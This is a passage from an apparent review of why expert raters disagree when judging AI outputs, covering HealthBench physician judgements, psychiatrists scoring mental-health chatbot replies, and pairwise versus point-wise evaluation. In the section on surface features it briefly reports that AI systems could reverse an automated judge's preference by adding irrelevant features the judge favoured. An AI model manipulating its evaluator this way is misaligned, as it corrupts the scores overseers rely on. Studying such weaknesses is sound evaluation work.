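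A few careful experts are the better choice when checking can find the errors that matter, such as a wrong dose or an invalid step in a proof. They are also enough when the claim is only about their own judgement. They are a weaker choice when careful experts would still disagree, for example about how much reassurance a patient should get or whether a research idea is exciting. On such questions, three raters may still have unusual tastes even if they spend an hour on each suggestion.

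Researchers can check whether a small panel's results are likely to hold more widely by asking a larger group to score part of the material. For example, three experts might score all 100 answers from each system while seven others score the answers to 30 of the questions just as carefully. If all ten raters favour one system to a similar degree on the shared questions, the three experts' results probably hold more widely. If the raters differ a lot, the researchers should report the full set of scores as the opinion of three people.

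## Why experts disagree about technical content

An agreement coefficient measures how far raters differ but not why. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), clinicians scored 147 answers from a maternal-health assistant on a scale from 0 to 4. Their average scores were high, but the single-rater ICC was 0.04 for safety and 0.31 for clarity. The paper attributes the lowest values to differences in strictness, other disagreement between raters and a narrow range of scores, which each need a different remedy.

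### Five sources of disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake or missed a flaw. Suppose an AI system writes up a medical visit and leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that the note either kept the instruction or didn't. If two clinicians disagree about that, one of them is wrong, and rereading the note will show which.

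Raters can often find their own mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people, mostly master's students, labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They stood by 89% of their own. Dropping the other 11% raised agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, but by then they had read one another's reasons, which may have persuaded some of them.

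Some raters are also more lenient than others. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted half of the user's last message from health conversations and asked whether the AI's answer dealt properly with the gap. Two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers. One accepted 26 and the other accepted 35.

When a criterion is vague, raters have to decide for themselves what they are scoring. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) describe an early trial of a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time, which the researchers attribute to limited training and unclear response options. For a later version, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 defined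 items. Pairs then differed 17% of the time, and the three raters of a conversation were not unanimous on 25% of judgements. Inter-rater reliability (alpha) was 0.77. The clinicians and conversations had also changed, so the form and the training may not explain all of the improvement.

When a question leaves out information, raters imagine different cases. For example, "yes" may be a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" unless the person asking has high blood pressure. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had crowd workers choose between pairs of answers, with or without this kind of information. Providing it raised agreement by about 3 to 9 percentage points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant.

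Experts can also hold different professional views of what makes a good suggestion. Two psychiatrists may agree that a chatbot's reply is kind and accurate and recommends professional help, but one may give it a lower score because it never reminds the user that they are talking to an AI. Neither has overlooked anything, and more detail about the user might not change either score.

| Source of disagreement | What can reduce it | What more raters can do |
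|---|---|---|
| Mistake or missed flaw | Rechecking, written reasons, training on commonly missed flaws | Make it likelier that somebody notices |
| Leniency | Concrete anchors, training on shared examples | Make the average less dependent on one strict or generous person |
| Vague criterion | Anchors that say what counts | Average over different readings of the criterion |
| Missing information | More context about the case | Average over the different cases that raters imagine |
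| Different professional views | A rule that settles the question for the study | Show how common each view is |

Adding raters makes the average rating steadier, but it doesn't make any two raters agree more often. Anchors and training can increase agreement even when the disagreement is about values, because raters can follow a rule they dislike. Their agreement then shows that they applied the rule consistently, not that they think it is a good one.

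### What 186 physicians disagreed about

The largest analysis of such disagreement uses HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with AI answers and written criteria for judging them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of these pairs. The criterion was met in 77% of judgements, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of pairs.

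Random verdicts with the same acceptance rate would differ in about 35% of cases, so the observed disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the yes-or-no labels by source, in the manner of generalizability theory:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
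| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share of the variance is only 2.4%, so a few unusually harsh or generous people did not cause most of the disputes. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Still, the physician variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a physician's acceptance rate would typically be about 7 percentage points above or below the average. That could matter if a single physician were deciding which answers to release.

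Borgohain and Mariathas overstate disagreement about particular cases by treating all of the leftover 81.8% as such disagreement. Their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but not for the answer, so if one answer to a question is excellent and another is terrible, the difference ends up in the leftover share even when every physician sees it.

Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in physicians' general leniency leaves about 58% due to disagreement over particular cases and momentary error. The remaining 23 or so percentage points come from differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

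#### Which cases they disputed

The criterion helped predict whether an answer passed, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed slightly more when a criterion used evaluative wording. Disagreement differed a little across medical specialties overall, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was significant after correction. A model using a numerical representation of each case's full text did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree about.

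Answer quality was more informative. Disagreement was lowest, at 1.9%, for answers that nearly everyone passed, and the fitted curve peaks for middling answers. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an answer with a 98% pass rate leaves little room for disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality without the case in question, the relationship weakened but remained. The evidence that physicians agree on bad answers is weaker. Disagreement was 38.5% among answers with a pass rate below half, but that group presumably includes many borderline answers.

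Missing information mattered too. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which gave 8,526 cases to compare:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases disputed | Odds of dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

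Physicians can disagree about an answer because the question lacks details about the user. When a user leaves out their age or their other medicines, each physician has to guess, and one may picture a healthy 30-year-old while another pictures an 80-year-old who takes blood thinners. Medical uncertainty doesn't necessarily cause disagreement, because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should say so.

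The published comparison is not enough to conclude that filling in the missing details would halve disagreement. It shows no adjustment for which criterion was being judged, and conversations with missing details may more often be judged on whether the AI asked for them. Criteria about seeking context were the most disputed group in HealthBench, at 30.0%. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues did add the details in their experiment, and agreement rose only modestly, although their raters were not experts.

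#### Stable opinions and momentary error

No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from momentary error. Adding physicians wouldn't help, because their verdicts would also mix the two in unknown proportions.

Having physicians rate even a modest number of cases twice would separate momentary error from stable differences between physicians. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases. If physicians reversed their own verdicts on 10% of cases when they saw them again some weeks later, momentary error would account for 10/22, or a little under half, of that disagreement, and stable differences would account for the rest. If they reversed only 2%, stable differences would account for nearly all of it.

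Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary error might make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variance. They base this on a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slides of atypical tissue again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The study is a reason to take momentary error seriously, but judging a slide differs from judging a paragraph of advice.

#### Whether specialists agree more

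Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that judging a case within one's own specialty affected disagreement (p = 0.40). This is weak evidence because they had to infer the physicians' specialties, which the dataset doesn't give. They used a language model to assign each conversation to a specialty, then assumed that a physician's specialty was the most common one among that physician's other cases. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases.

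Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist who judged a typical mix could easily have been labelled a family doctor. Errors like this mix the two groups and hide any difference between them. Asking the physicians what they practise would give a much better test.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

HealthBench used many physicians but collected few judgements per case and did not record the physicians' reasons. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then independently scored every reply on eight criteria from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The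 researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Criterion | ICC for one rater | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
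| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight coefficients are poor by the usual labels. Even for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings, the ICCs were only 0.223 to 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was greatest for replies about suicide and self-harm. This is broadly right, since seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned those topics, but their table shows marginally more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores typically differed from the three raters' mean by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap between the suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit categories is only 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed considerably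 in every category.

#### The argument against averaging

From these results and the interviews, Jafari and colleagues argue that researchers should not simply average experts' scores. The argument has three steps:

1. The disagreement is systematic, so it is not random error.
2. It follows from coherent clinical outlooks, each of which a reasonable psychiatrist could hold.
3. Averaging therefore erases information and produces a score that reflects nobody's judgement.

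The scores are strong evidence that the disagreement is systematic. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries criterion, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

However, systematic disagreement can arise simply because some raters are more lenient than others. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. Alpha also drops below zero when raters use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the replies alike. The ICC for the same scores is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings were weakly similar on average. The published averages and coefficients suggest that differences in how high each psychiatrist scored overall account for roughly 70% of the variance in boundaries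 scores. Without those differences, the ICC would be about 0.3, which is still poor but no worse than for the other criteria.

The interviews are evidence that the experts differed in more than leniency. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This difference in criteria explains the gap in their boundary scores well, and it could not have been found from the scores alone.

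The outlooks explain the other scores less well. C's harm scores averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on a rubric where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least potential harm in the replies. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most, which would fit a generally critical view of AI. This shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for a result that the scores contradict. C could consistently think that the replies were harmless but inadequate, but that is a different outlook from the one in the paper.

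The rubric's wording may also have caused some of the gap on boundaries. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", and the description of a 2 begins with "no disclaimer". C's strict standard is close to this wording, and A's is more generous. But the description of a 2 also mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a modest reply without a disclaimer doesn't clearly fit any score. The rubric that Bentley and colleagues used classifies failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A similar rule might have brought A's and C's scores much closer together, even if their views of psychiatry stayed the same.

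The researchers also conducted the interviews after the scoring, and used them to explain patterns they had already found. It would be more convincing to have a larger group of psychiatrists state their outlooks first, then check whether those with similar outlooks give more similar scores. Jafari and colleagues do recommend that experts declare their outlook before rating, though mainly so that users of the data can see whose standards it reflects.

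Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C gives a 3, which in this rubric means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still a little too directive, a view neither rater holds. But their separate judgments are lost only if the researchers discard the individual scores, and those are worth keeping only if the difference between them means something. If C had misread the scale, the researchers should correct the scores. The case against averaging therefore depends mostly on the claim about clinical outlooks, which has the weakest support of the three steps.

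#### From three people to a profession

Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. This is fair, because one panel is enough to show that trained psychiatrists can disagree this much. But they also claim that larger panels could not resolve the disagreement, and a panel of three can't establish that.

One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Even if the three had been a random sample of psychiatrists, the 95% interval for the share who hold this view would run from about 1% to 91%. This psychiatrist could therefore be an outlier who would barely affect a larger panel's results, or the profession could be evenly split, in which case more raters would only confirm the split. The researchers also chose the three for their different specialties, outlooks and patients, which is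 a good way to find disagreement but probably exaggerates how common it is.

Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), senior clinicians rated advice for people with diabetes. The single-rater ICC for clinical accuracy was 0.087, the same as the psychiatrists' value for boundaries. Competing philosophies of diabetes care seem an unlikely explanation. A narrow range of quality in the advice or hurried checking could produce the same value.

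Clinicians can also agree closely about suicide risk, and in the study by Bentley and colleagues their alpha was 0.77. But those clinicians all worked for one company and used a detailed rubric that had already settled several contested questions. The chatbots' behaviour also varied widely, which makes a high coefficient easier to reach. Even with the rubric, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was that one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

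### When a decision needs one answer

Someone still has to make a decision when experts disagree, which is the obvious reply to Jafari and colleagues. A clinic's chatbot, for example, either reminds users that it is an AI or doesn't. But averaging the ratings is only one way to decide. Suppose three psychiatrists rate a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the cut-off is 3. The reply passes on the average (3.3) and on the median (4), but it fails if any expert can veto it. A veto makes more sense if the low score reflects a danger the others missed than if it reflects one expert's unusual taste in writing style.

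Jafari and colleagues would still average ratings for criteria on which experts agree well enough, but would treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, they would give more weight to experts whose outlook suits that purpose. This is reasonable, but someone has to choose the outlook and defend the choice.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding what a disagreement means separately for each criterion. In their view, researchers should resolve disagreements about whether a note kept an emergency instruction. When experts disagree about whether a note is complete enough, researchers should keep the range of answers and report whether the conclusions depend on whose view they adopt. They cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.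 The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement served as the reference, so a single accuracy figure would have been misleading.

Experts who disagree about scores may still agree about what to do. If A and C both score system X above system Y, a buyer can choose X without settling what a score of 4 means. Adding a short reminder that the user is talking to an AI would satisfy C, and A might not mind. Someone like B, however, would object if the reminder made replies so cold that people stopped using the service. Researchers could learn more by testing that with users than by asking the psychiatrists for another round of scores.

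Researchers should therefore publish every rater's scores and state the rule they used to turn those scores into a decision. This takes very little work and lets readers with different priorities apply a different rule.

### What raters have the time and knowledge to check

Experts may disagree about technical content partly because it is harder to check. A clinician can spot jargon by reading, but judging a diagnosis may require going back over the symptoms and ruling out alternatives. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools that advise patients how urgently they need care, two clinicians scored several qualities from 1 to 6. Their scores matched exactly 90% of the time for jargon but only 25% of the time for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because their scores for coherence, which a reader can judge from the text, matched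 only 30% of the time.

Time limits how much raters can check. The three psychiatrists each gave 2,880 scores, and conceptual arguments can take 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. A rater who can't spend that long has to rely on whether a claim sounds right.

If nobody checks, raters may agree perfectly. Suppose an answer contains a false claim and each of two raters independently has the same chance of noticing it:

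| Chance that each rater notices | Both miss it | Both notice it | One notices it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 81% | 18% | 82% |

Raters who nearly always miss a flaw agree with each other as often as raters who nearly always catch it. If a study gets careless raters to check half of the claims, agreement drops from 82% to 50%, even though the ratings become more informative. A researcher who picked the protocol with the highest agreement would therefore pick the one with careless raters.

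The physicians agreed on 77.5% of HealthBench cases, but some of those agreements may be shared mistakes, which an analysis of disagreement can't reveal.

Majority voting handles missed flaws poorly. If three raters each have a 10% chance of noticing a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 27%, but the chance that a majority does is only about 3%. The other two would usually outvote the one who noticed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating settled 2,537 of 2,770 answers that had no agreed label for correctness. That is an efficient way to get labels, but it can't show that the physicians in the majority had checked more carefully. For factual criteria, asking the dissenter for a reason and checking it is safer than counting votes.

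Raters can also share a blind spot. If they all trained before a guideline changed, for instance, they may all miss that a recommendation is outdated. Shared aids can have a similar effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. If every rater on a panel saw the same wrong suggestion, many might make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the ratings look more reliable than they were.

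Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who compare their verdicts with an automated judge's should review a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements. Human panels could do the same, ideally with a reviewer who has more time or different training and hasn't seen the scores. Letting raters mark a claim as "could not verify" would also help. On an ordinary 5-point scale, a rater who has checked a dose and one who merely found it plausible can both give a 4, and readers can't tell the two ratings apart.

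## Scoring one suggestion or choosing between two

When experts give very different scores, researchers can instead ask them which of two suggestions is better. A rater who can't decide whether a suggestion deserves a 3 or a 4 may still be sure that it is better than another.

### How choices become a scale

Thurstone assumed that a judge's impression of the same specimen varies a little from one look to the next. The better of two specimens therefore wins nearly every comparison when they are far apart in quality but loses some when they are close, so its share of wins indicates how far apart they are. Thurstone modeled the variation with a bell curve, so a specimen that wins 84% of the time is ahead by one standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

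Studies of AI often use a similar model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the position of suggestion $i$ on the scale. Two suggestions with the same position each win half the time, and a suggestion one unit ahead wins 73% of the time. Software finds the positions that make the observed choices most likely. If A beats B in three comparisons out of four, A is ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units. If B beats C equally often, A should be 2.2 units ahead of C and win 90% of their comparisons. Researchers can check this prediction, and it fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

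Adding the same constant $c$ to every position leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because $(s_i + c) - (s_j + c) = s_i - s_j$. Positions of −1, 0 and 1 predict the same choices as 99, 100 and 101. Comparisons therefore show the order of the answers and the distances between them, but not how good any answer is on its own. If one answer recommended five times the safe dose of a drug and another recommended ten times, pharmacists would choose the first every time, and their choices would look the same as a clear preference between two safe answers.

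Pairwise comparisons don't give an absolute level of quality, which also makes it hard to compare results from different studies. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers compared research ideas written by AI systems. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry positions in the units used for chess players. GPT-5.1 came first with 1293.8, 17 points ahead of the next system, which means that experts would prefer its ideas to that system's about 52% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 1099.5 in computer science but only 854.8 in a small biology pilot. The rating fell at least partly because DeepSeek faced stronger rivals in the pilot, so the drop doesn't show that it was worse at biology. The average rating was about 1000 in both rankings, but the pilot had only four systems, two of which had come first and second in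 computer science.

The distances between suggestions also depend on the raters. A hurried panel will choose the worse suggestion more often than a careful one, which makes the suggestions look closer together.

### What happens to leniency

In the made-up table of three raters, whose scores differ only in leniency, all three would give the same verdict in every comparison. The model of a score explains why. When rater $j$ compares suggestions 1 and 2, the difference between the two impressions is

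$$(Q_1 - Q_2) + (P_{1j} - P_{2j}) + (E_{1j} - E_{2j})$$

The rater's leniency, $L_j$, was part of both impressions, so it cancels. The rater's particular reactions and momentary errors remain, so comparisons don't solve the problem of a small panel with unusual tastes.

The same table also shows that comparisons can lose information about how far apart two suggestions are. Suggestion 1 wins every time, and any finite lead would imply an occasional loss, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry lead is infinite. Analysts can add an assumption that pulls extreme positions back towards the rest, but then the assumption partly determines the distances. By contrast, every rater scored suggestion 1 exactly one point above suggestion 2.

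Researchers can also remove leniency without comparisons, by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. In the table, this makes the three sets of scores identical. The method works whenever all the raters score the same suggestions, so leniency alone doesn't justify using comparisons.

### Whether experts agree more

Advocates of comparison argue that raters who compare don't need a shared scale, so they agree more, which makes the results better. The most direct test of the claims about scales and agreement is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings. Five specialists judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five judged 50 landscapes and five judged 50 figure paintings. Each specialist scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition,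 artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the specialists compared 612 pairs of these paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

The specialists used the rating scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score throughout. One specialist's scores averaged 2.30 and another's averaged 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Choosing between two avoids these differences, but specialists also differed, to a smaller degree, in how often they called a tie. Some never did, while one did so for 25.7% of pairs. Raters who compare still need to agree on how small a difference should count as a tie.

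Agreement was higher for comparisons:

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Krippendorff's alpha on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| Pairs on which all five specialists agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Kendall's W is 1 if all raters put the paintings in the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. To calculate alpha for the ratings, the researchers turned them into choices, so that a painting rated 4 counted as chosen over one rated 3, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

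The difference in W overstates the advantage of comparison. Each painting appeared in about 24 of a specialist's comparisons but received only one rating per quality, so the order from comparisons used more data. Alpha is fairer because it uses one verdict per pair, but the rating scale still put ratings at a disadvantage. With only five possible scores for 50 paintings, at least 18% of all possible pairs must tie, however well the specialist can tell them apart. A scale with more points might have narrowed the gap. The specialists had also seen every painting before they began comparing, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

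The experts in this study judged paintings, which a specialist can take in at a glance and which contain no claims to verify. The study is good evidence that comparison can help experts agree about aesthetic quality, but it doesn't show how much comparison would help doctors judging two pages of advice.

#### Translations

A study of professional translators is somewhat closer, because the raters had to read. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, the same three translators judged each machine translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations shown side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for their verdicts on which translation was better, or whether the two tied:

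| Language pair | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The largest gain came from marking errors side by side. Simply choosing the better translation produced almost no gain for English to German, which suggests that the second translation helped mainly by drawing attention to errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. In a check of 50 passages, translators had marked many accuracy errors side by side that they missed when they saw one translation at a time.

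The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, with other projects in between, so some of the difference could come from experience.

The results by length matter more for AI advice. For the shortest English-to-German passages, alpha was 0.19 for single translations and 0.31 for simple choices. For the longest, which averaged 129 words, it was 0.23 for single translations and 0.16 for choices. For Chinese to English, choosing also had a clear advantage with the shortest passages and almost none with the longest. Each group contained only 34 to 74 passages, so these figures are rough. Many AI suggestions are much longer than 129 words, and a rater who has to keep two long texts in mind may find choosing harder than scoring.

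#### Research ideas

Chen and colleagues tested pairwise comparison on long technical suggestions. They gave 24 AI systems the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper and asked each system to propose new research. The systems were 14 language models and ten versions of more elaborate research agents. A panel of researchers then made over 6,000 comparisons without knowing which systems had written the proposals. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

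When two or more researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with about 50% for random choices. Agreement was slightly lower for novelty (54.4%) and feasibility (53.8%). Chen and colleagues consider this agreement comparable to that of earlier expert reviews of research ideas, so most of the disagreement remained when researchers compared ideas in pairs.

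The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, which is hard to reconcile with 56.8% agreement. About 11% of all votes on overall quality were ties. If ties were equally common among the repeated votes, alpha should be below 0.4 even under the most favorable assumptions. Perhaps the researchers calculated alpha on something other than individual votes.

The ranking of systems was much more stable than the individual choices. Chen and colleagues repeatedly recalculated it from random halves of the researchers, and the results correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average. Individual tastes largely average out when dozens of people vote, but they would not in a panel of three.

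#### Pairs that are nearly equal

Raters can also disagree because two suggestions are about equally good. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers judged answers that people and a language model had written from search results. After correction for workers' estimated competence, alpha was 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 for single ratings. Before the correction, alpha for comparisons was only 0.19.

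Three of the researchers then judged, as experts, 30 pairs on which the crowd had been divided. They agreed little with one another (average alpha 0.03) and chose the neutral option more often than the crowd did, which was probably the right response to many of those pairs. Low agreement on near-ties does little harm if the aim is to pick a good suggestion, because either one would do.

### Whether the results are better

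Higher agreement between raters helps only if they agree on the right thing. *JudgmentBench* tests this with legal work of deliberately varied quality. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate responses to 30 legal tasks, with instructions about depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response of each kind against a detailed rubric or compared the three in pairs. The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience.

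The lawyers chose the response from the higher quality level in 66.9% of comparisons. Rubric scores ranked the higher-level response first only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the order from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubric scores. The contrast looks much larger after pooling because combining about 17 lawyers' judgements turns a modest but consistent preference into a nearly correct order.

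Leniency can't explain the result, because each lawyer who used the rubric on a task scored all three responses. The rubric may be part of the explanation. When the researchers compared responses criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so the rubric scores often didn't reflect the differences that the instructions had created. A single overall score from 1 to 10 might have captured more of them. The study therefore supports comparison over these particular rubrics, but not necessarily over point-wise rating in general.

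Length complicates the result further because the better responses were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker responses so that they were longer instead, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the altered pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for better responses was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, the better response would win only about 56% of the time without the help of length, close to the rubric's 54.2%. However, the researchers didn't repeat the test with the rubric, so its figure may also include some effect of length. The 66% may not all be bias either, since covering more exceptions takes more words.

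#### When the two formats conflict

The two formats can rank items in much the same order. For one dataset, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and Bradley-Terry positions from human comparisons.

Ratings of single suggestions and rankings of pairs can conflict. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with those from rankings 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. A model trained on rankings also beat one trained on ratings when the evaluation used rankings, but not when it used ratings. The models are now old, but the finding is still a reason not to choose a format after seeing which one favours a system.

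A correlation of 0.85 and a conflict rate of 60% can both hold because a correlation over a whole set depends heavily on suggestions that are far apart in quality, which both formats can usually put in the right order. Many of the conflicts probably involve close pairs, where a rater might give both suggestions a 4 but still prefer one when asked to choose. The professional translators showed a similar pattern. Their error marks for single translations agreed with their direct choices on only about 55% of pairs of passages, partly because they called many more ties when they saw both translations together. When the researchers averaged over all the passages, both methods favoured the same system in nine of ten comparisons, and the direct choices showed no significant difference in the tenth.

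### Length, style and other surface features

With two suggestions side by side, a rater can easily see which is longer, tidier or more confident. If raters judge by those features instead of reading carefully, comparison could make bias worse. There is evidence of this for automated judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI systems could reverse a judge's preference by adding irrelevant features the judge liked, and that absolute scores were harder to manipulate.

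*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges on pairs of answers in which one followed the instructions and the other only looked better. GPT-4o-mini identified the correct answer 78% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 68% when it compared them. For the stronger GPT-4o, the figures were 88% and 86%. The researchers also read 100 explanations that had led to wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the worse answer but chosen it anyway.

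On ordinary questions, comparison usually did better. GPT-4o matched human preferences 69% of the time when it compared answers and 52% when it scored them separately, perhaps partly because separate scores often tie. The best format for an automated judge therefore depends on whether the answers are designed to fool it. All of these judges are much weaker than current models, and GPT-4o's small gap on answers designed to fool it suggests that the problem may shrink as judges improve.

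No comparable evidence exists for human experts. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by using only some of the information. Those studies make the idea plausible, but they didn't have experts judge the same technical suggestions in both formats.

The closest evidence comes from *JudgmentBench*, in which lawyers comparing responses seemed to favour longer ones. Rubric scores were not tested for the same tendency, so it is unclear whether comparison strengthened it. In *Ideation Arena*, researchers who compared ideas from systems of similar strength chose the longer one 55.8% of the time for overall quality and 58.7% for specificity. The preference was mild, and a more specific proposal naturally takes more space. Experts who score one answer at a time can also favour longer answers, as Ozcan and Allaf's orthodontists did.

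A proper test of whether comparison worsens the bias toward longer suggestions would have the same experts score suggestions one at a time and also choose between them in pairs, with length varied but substance unchanged. If padding a suggestion raised its chance of being chosen by more than its separate scores would predict, comparison would be making the bias worse.

### What each format costs

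A rater's workload depends on the number of judgements and the time each one takes. To compare two systems on 100 questions, a rater gives 200 scores or makes 100 choices. With ten systems, the rater gives 1,000 scores or, to compare every pair on every question, makes 4,500 choices. In general, rating $m$ suggestions for a question takes $m$ scores, while comparing every pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ choices.

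This explains why studies report opposite results:

| Study | Point-wise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| *JudgmentBench*, three responses per task | 4.73 minutes per rubric score (median) | 1.92 minutes per choice (median) |
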